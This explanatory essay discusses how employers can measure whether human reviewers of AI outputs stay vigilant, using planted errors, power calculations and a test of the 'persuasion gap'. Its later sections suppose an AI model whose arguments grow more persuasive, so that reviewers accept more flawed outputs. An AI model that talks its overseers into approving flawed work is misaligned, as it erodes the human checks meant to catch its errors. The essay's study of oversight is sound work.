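Mitchell and colleagues list six kinds of measures: friction at the moment of decision, choices about which actions need approval, monitoring of reviewers, training, scheduling and the design of the reviewer's role. The list is a useful starting point for an employer, but the paper tests none of them, and the evidence it cites varies a lot.

Breaks are the most studied change. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment on rest and vigilance. Short pauses helped in older laboratory studies, but the studies of airport screeners and mammogram readers found no clear gain in accuracy from breaks.

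The paper cites studies on rotation between tasks, but the people in them monitored automated systems or supervised several unmanned vehicles rather than judging AI outputs. Rotation might relieve boredom, and switching between AI-assisted and unassisted work could keep skills alive. However, it could also move a code reviewer away from the project they know best, where they are most likely to notice a problem. For sharing long oversight tasks between shifts, the paper cites a US regulation on flight crews' working hours, which is a precedent rather than a test.

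The paper labels other items as its own proposals. These include recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an AI's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. The advice to keep reviewers separate from people who gain when an output passes seems sensible even if no one has tested it.

An employer could test breaks or rotation by assigning them at random to some teams and comparing how many errors each team catches. The employer would need to know which outputs contain errors, just as airports know which X-ray images contain fake threats inserted by threat image projection.

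### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose an employer wants to know whether reviewers' hit rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the test's power), with a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The number of seeded errors needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

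where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the first factor is 7.84, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the squared difference is 0.04. The result is 78.4, or 79 seeded errors in each period. With only 40 errors, the test would miss a real decline of this size about half the time.

If 2% of items carry a seeded error, 79 errors require 3,950 items per period. An approver who answers 200 prompts a day would need about 20 working days to review that many. A code reviewer who checks 100 changes a month would need more than three years for each period. Detecting a smaller decline, such as a fall from 80% to 70%, takes far more: 291 errors, or 14,550 items, in each period.

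Most employers would therefore have to pool results across reviewers. Twenty reviewers who each get four seeded errors supply 80, and each has to check only 200 items. If different people work in the two periods, the test needs somewhat more errors, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.1 between a reviewer's results, the requirement rises by 30%, to about 103. The errors also have to vary between reviewers, because if all twenty get the same four, the score mostly reflects those particular errors.

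A pooled score can't show which reviewer has stopped reading. If 19 reviewers catch 80% of the errors and the twentieth approves everything, the average is still 76%. But testing each reviewer separately will, on average, wrongly flag one in 20 of those whose performance hasn't changed. It seems fairest to use the pooled score to judge the task and the tools, and to follow up a poor individual score with more seeded errors before drawing any conclusion about the person.

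### Seeds that mislead the employer

If the errors planted in a test are too easy, reviewers' scores can hold steady while their reviewing gets worse. A reviewer who no longer follows a program's logic may still notice a missing bracket. As at airports, the employer has to replace the easiest planted errors, ideally with ones that reviewers catch only about half the time.

Reviewers may also recognise the seeds, though this is less likely if the seeds contain errors the current model made in real work. Before using a batch of seeds, the employer could mix it with flawed outputs that were not planted and ask experienced colleagues to pick out the seeds. If they do better than chance, the reviewers will too. The review system also has to withdraw each seed as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that a planted fault in a payment system, for example, never reaches a customer.

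Seeding errors raises their base rate, which can also inflate the score. Seeding at 0.5% instead of 2% would reduce this distortion but require 15,800 items to supply 79 errors. A large employer could randomly assign some reviewers to a 1% seeding rate and others to 4%. If the 4% group catches a clearly larger share of its seeded errors, the score at either rate probably overstates how many flaws reviewers would catch without seeding.

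Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim for it. Ben, the reviewer from the earlier example whose hit rate had fallen to 60%, could get back to 80% without judging any better if he rejected about 25% of sound outputs instead of 10%. Reviewers might also tell each other which errors are appearing, or look only for the kinds the employer tends to plant.

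Counting the sound outputs that reviewers reject would expose Ben's shortcut. The other problems are harder to solve by measurement, and they get worse as more depends on the score. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed seeds with a break, a rotation or retraining, which gives reviewers less reason to cheat than a threat to their pay would.

### Measuring the persuasion gap with seeds

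The same method can measure the persuasion gap. The employer prepares two versions of each flawed output, one with the AI's argument for it and one without, and randomly assigns each reviewer one of the two. Detecting a gap between 40% acceptance with the argument and 20% without it takes 79 outputs of each version, by the same formula.

If every ordinary output comes with an explanation, reviewers will find outputs without one suspicious, and the gap between the two versions will seem larger than it is. The employer can prevent this by also removing the explanation from a random share of ordinary outputs, or by replacing it with a neutral summary. The test also needs sound outputs in both versions, as a trial of training does.

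Detecting a change in the gap takes many more seeds, because chance affects all four acceptance rates in the comparison. If the acceptance rate for seeds without an argument stays at 20%, the employer needs about 157 seeds of each version in each period, or 628 in total, to detect a gap that widens from 20 to 40 points. Only a large team could manage this within a few months.

A third version helps explain a change. In the later period, some reviewers get the flawed output with an argument from the original model, and others get the same output with one that the current model wrote for it. The figures below are hypothetical shares of flawed outputs that reviewers accept.

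| | No argument | Original model's argument | Current model's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 20% | 40% | – |
| Month 7, model more persuasive | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| Month 7, reviewers easier to persuade | 20% | 55% | 55% |
| Month 7, reviewers approve a quarter of outputs unread | 40% | 55% | 55% |

In ordinary work, where reviewers see only the current model's arguments, all three situations in month 7 would look the same, with 55% of flaws accepted. The other two columns distinguish them. If the model has become more persuasive, the employer should hide or limit its arguments. If reviewers have become easier to persuade, they may need a booster or a different way of working. If reviewers are approving outputs unread, those measures would do little, and the employer should look first at the workload and the number of prompts.
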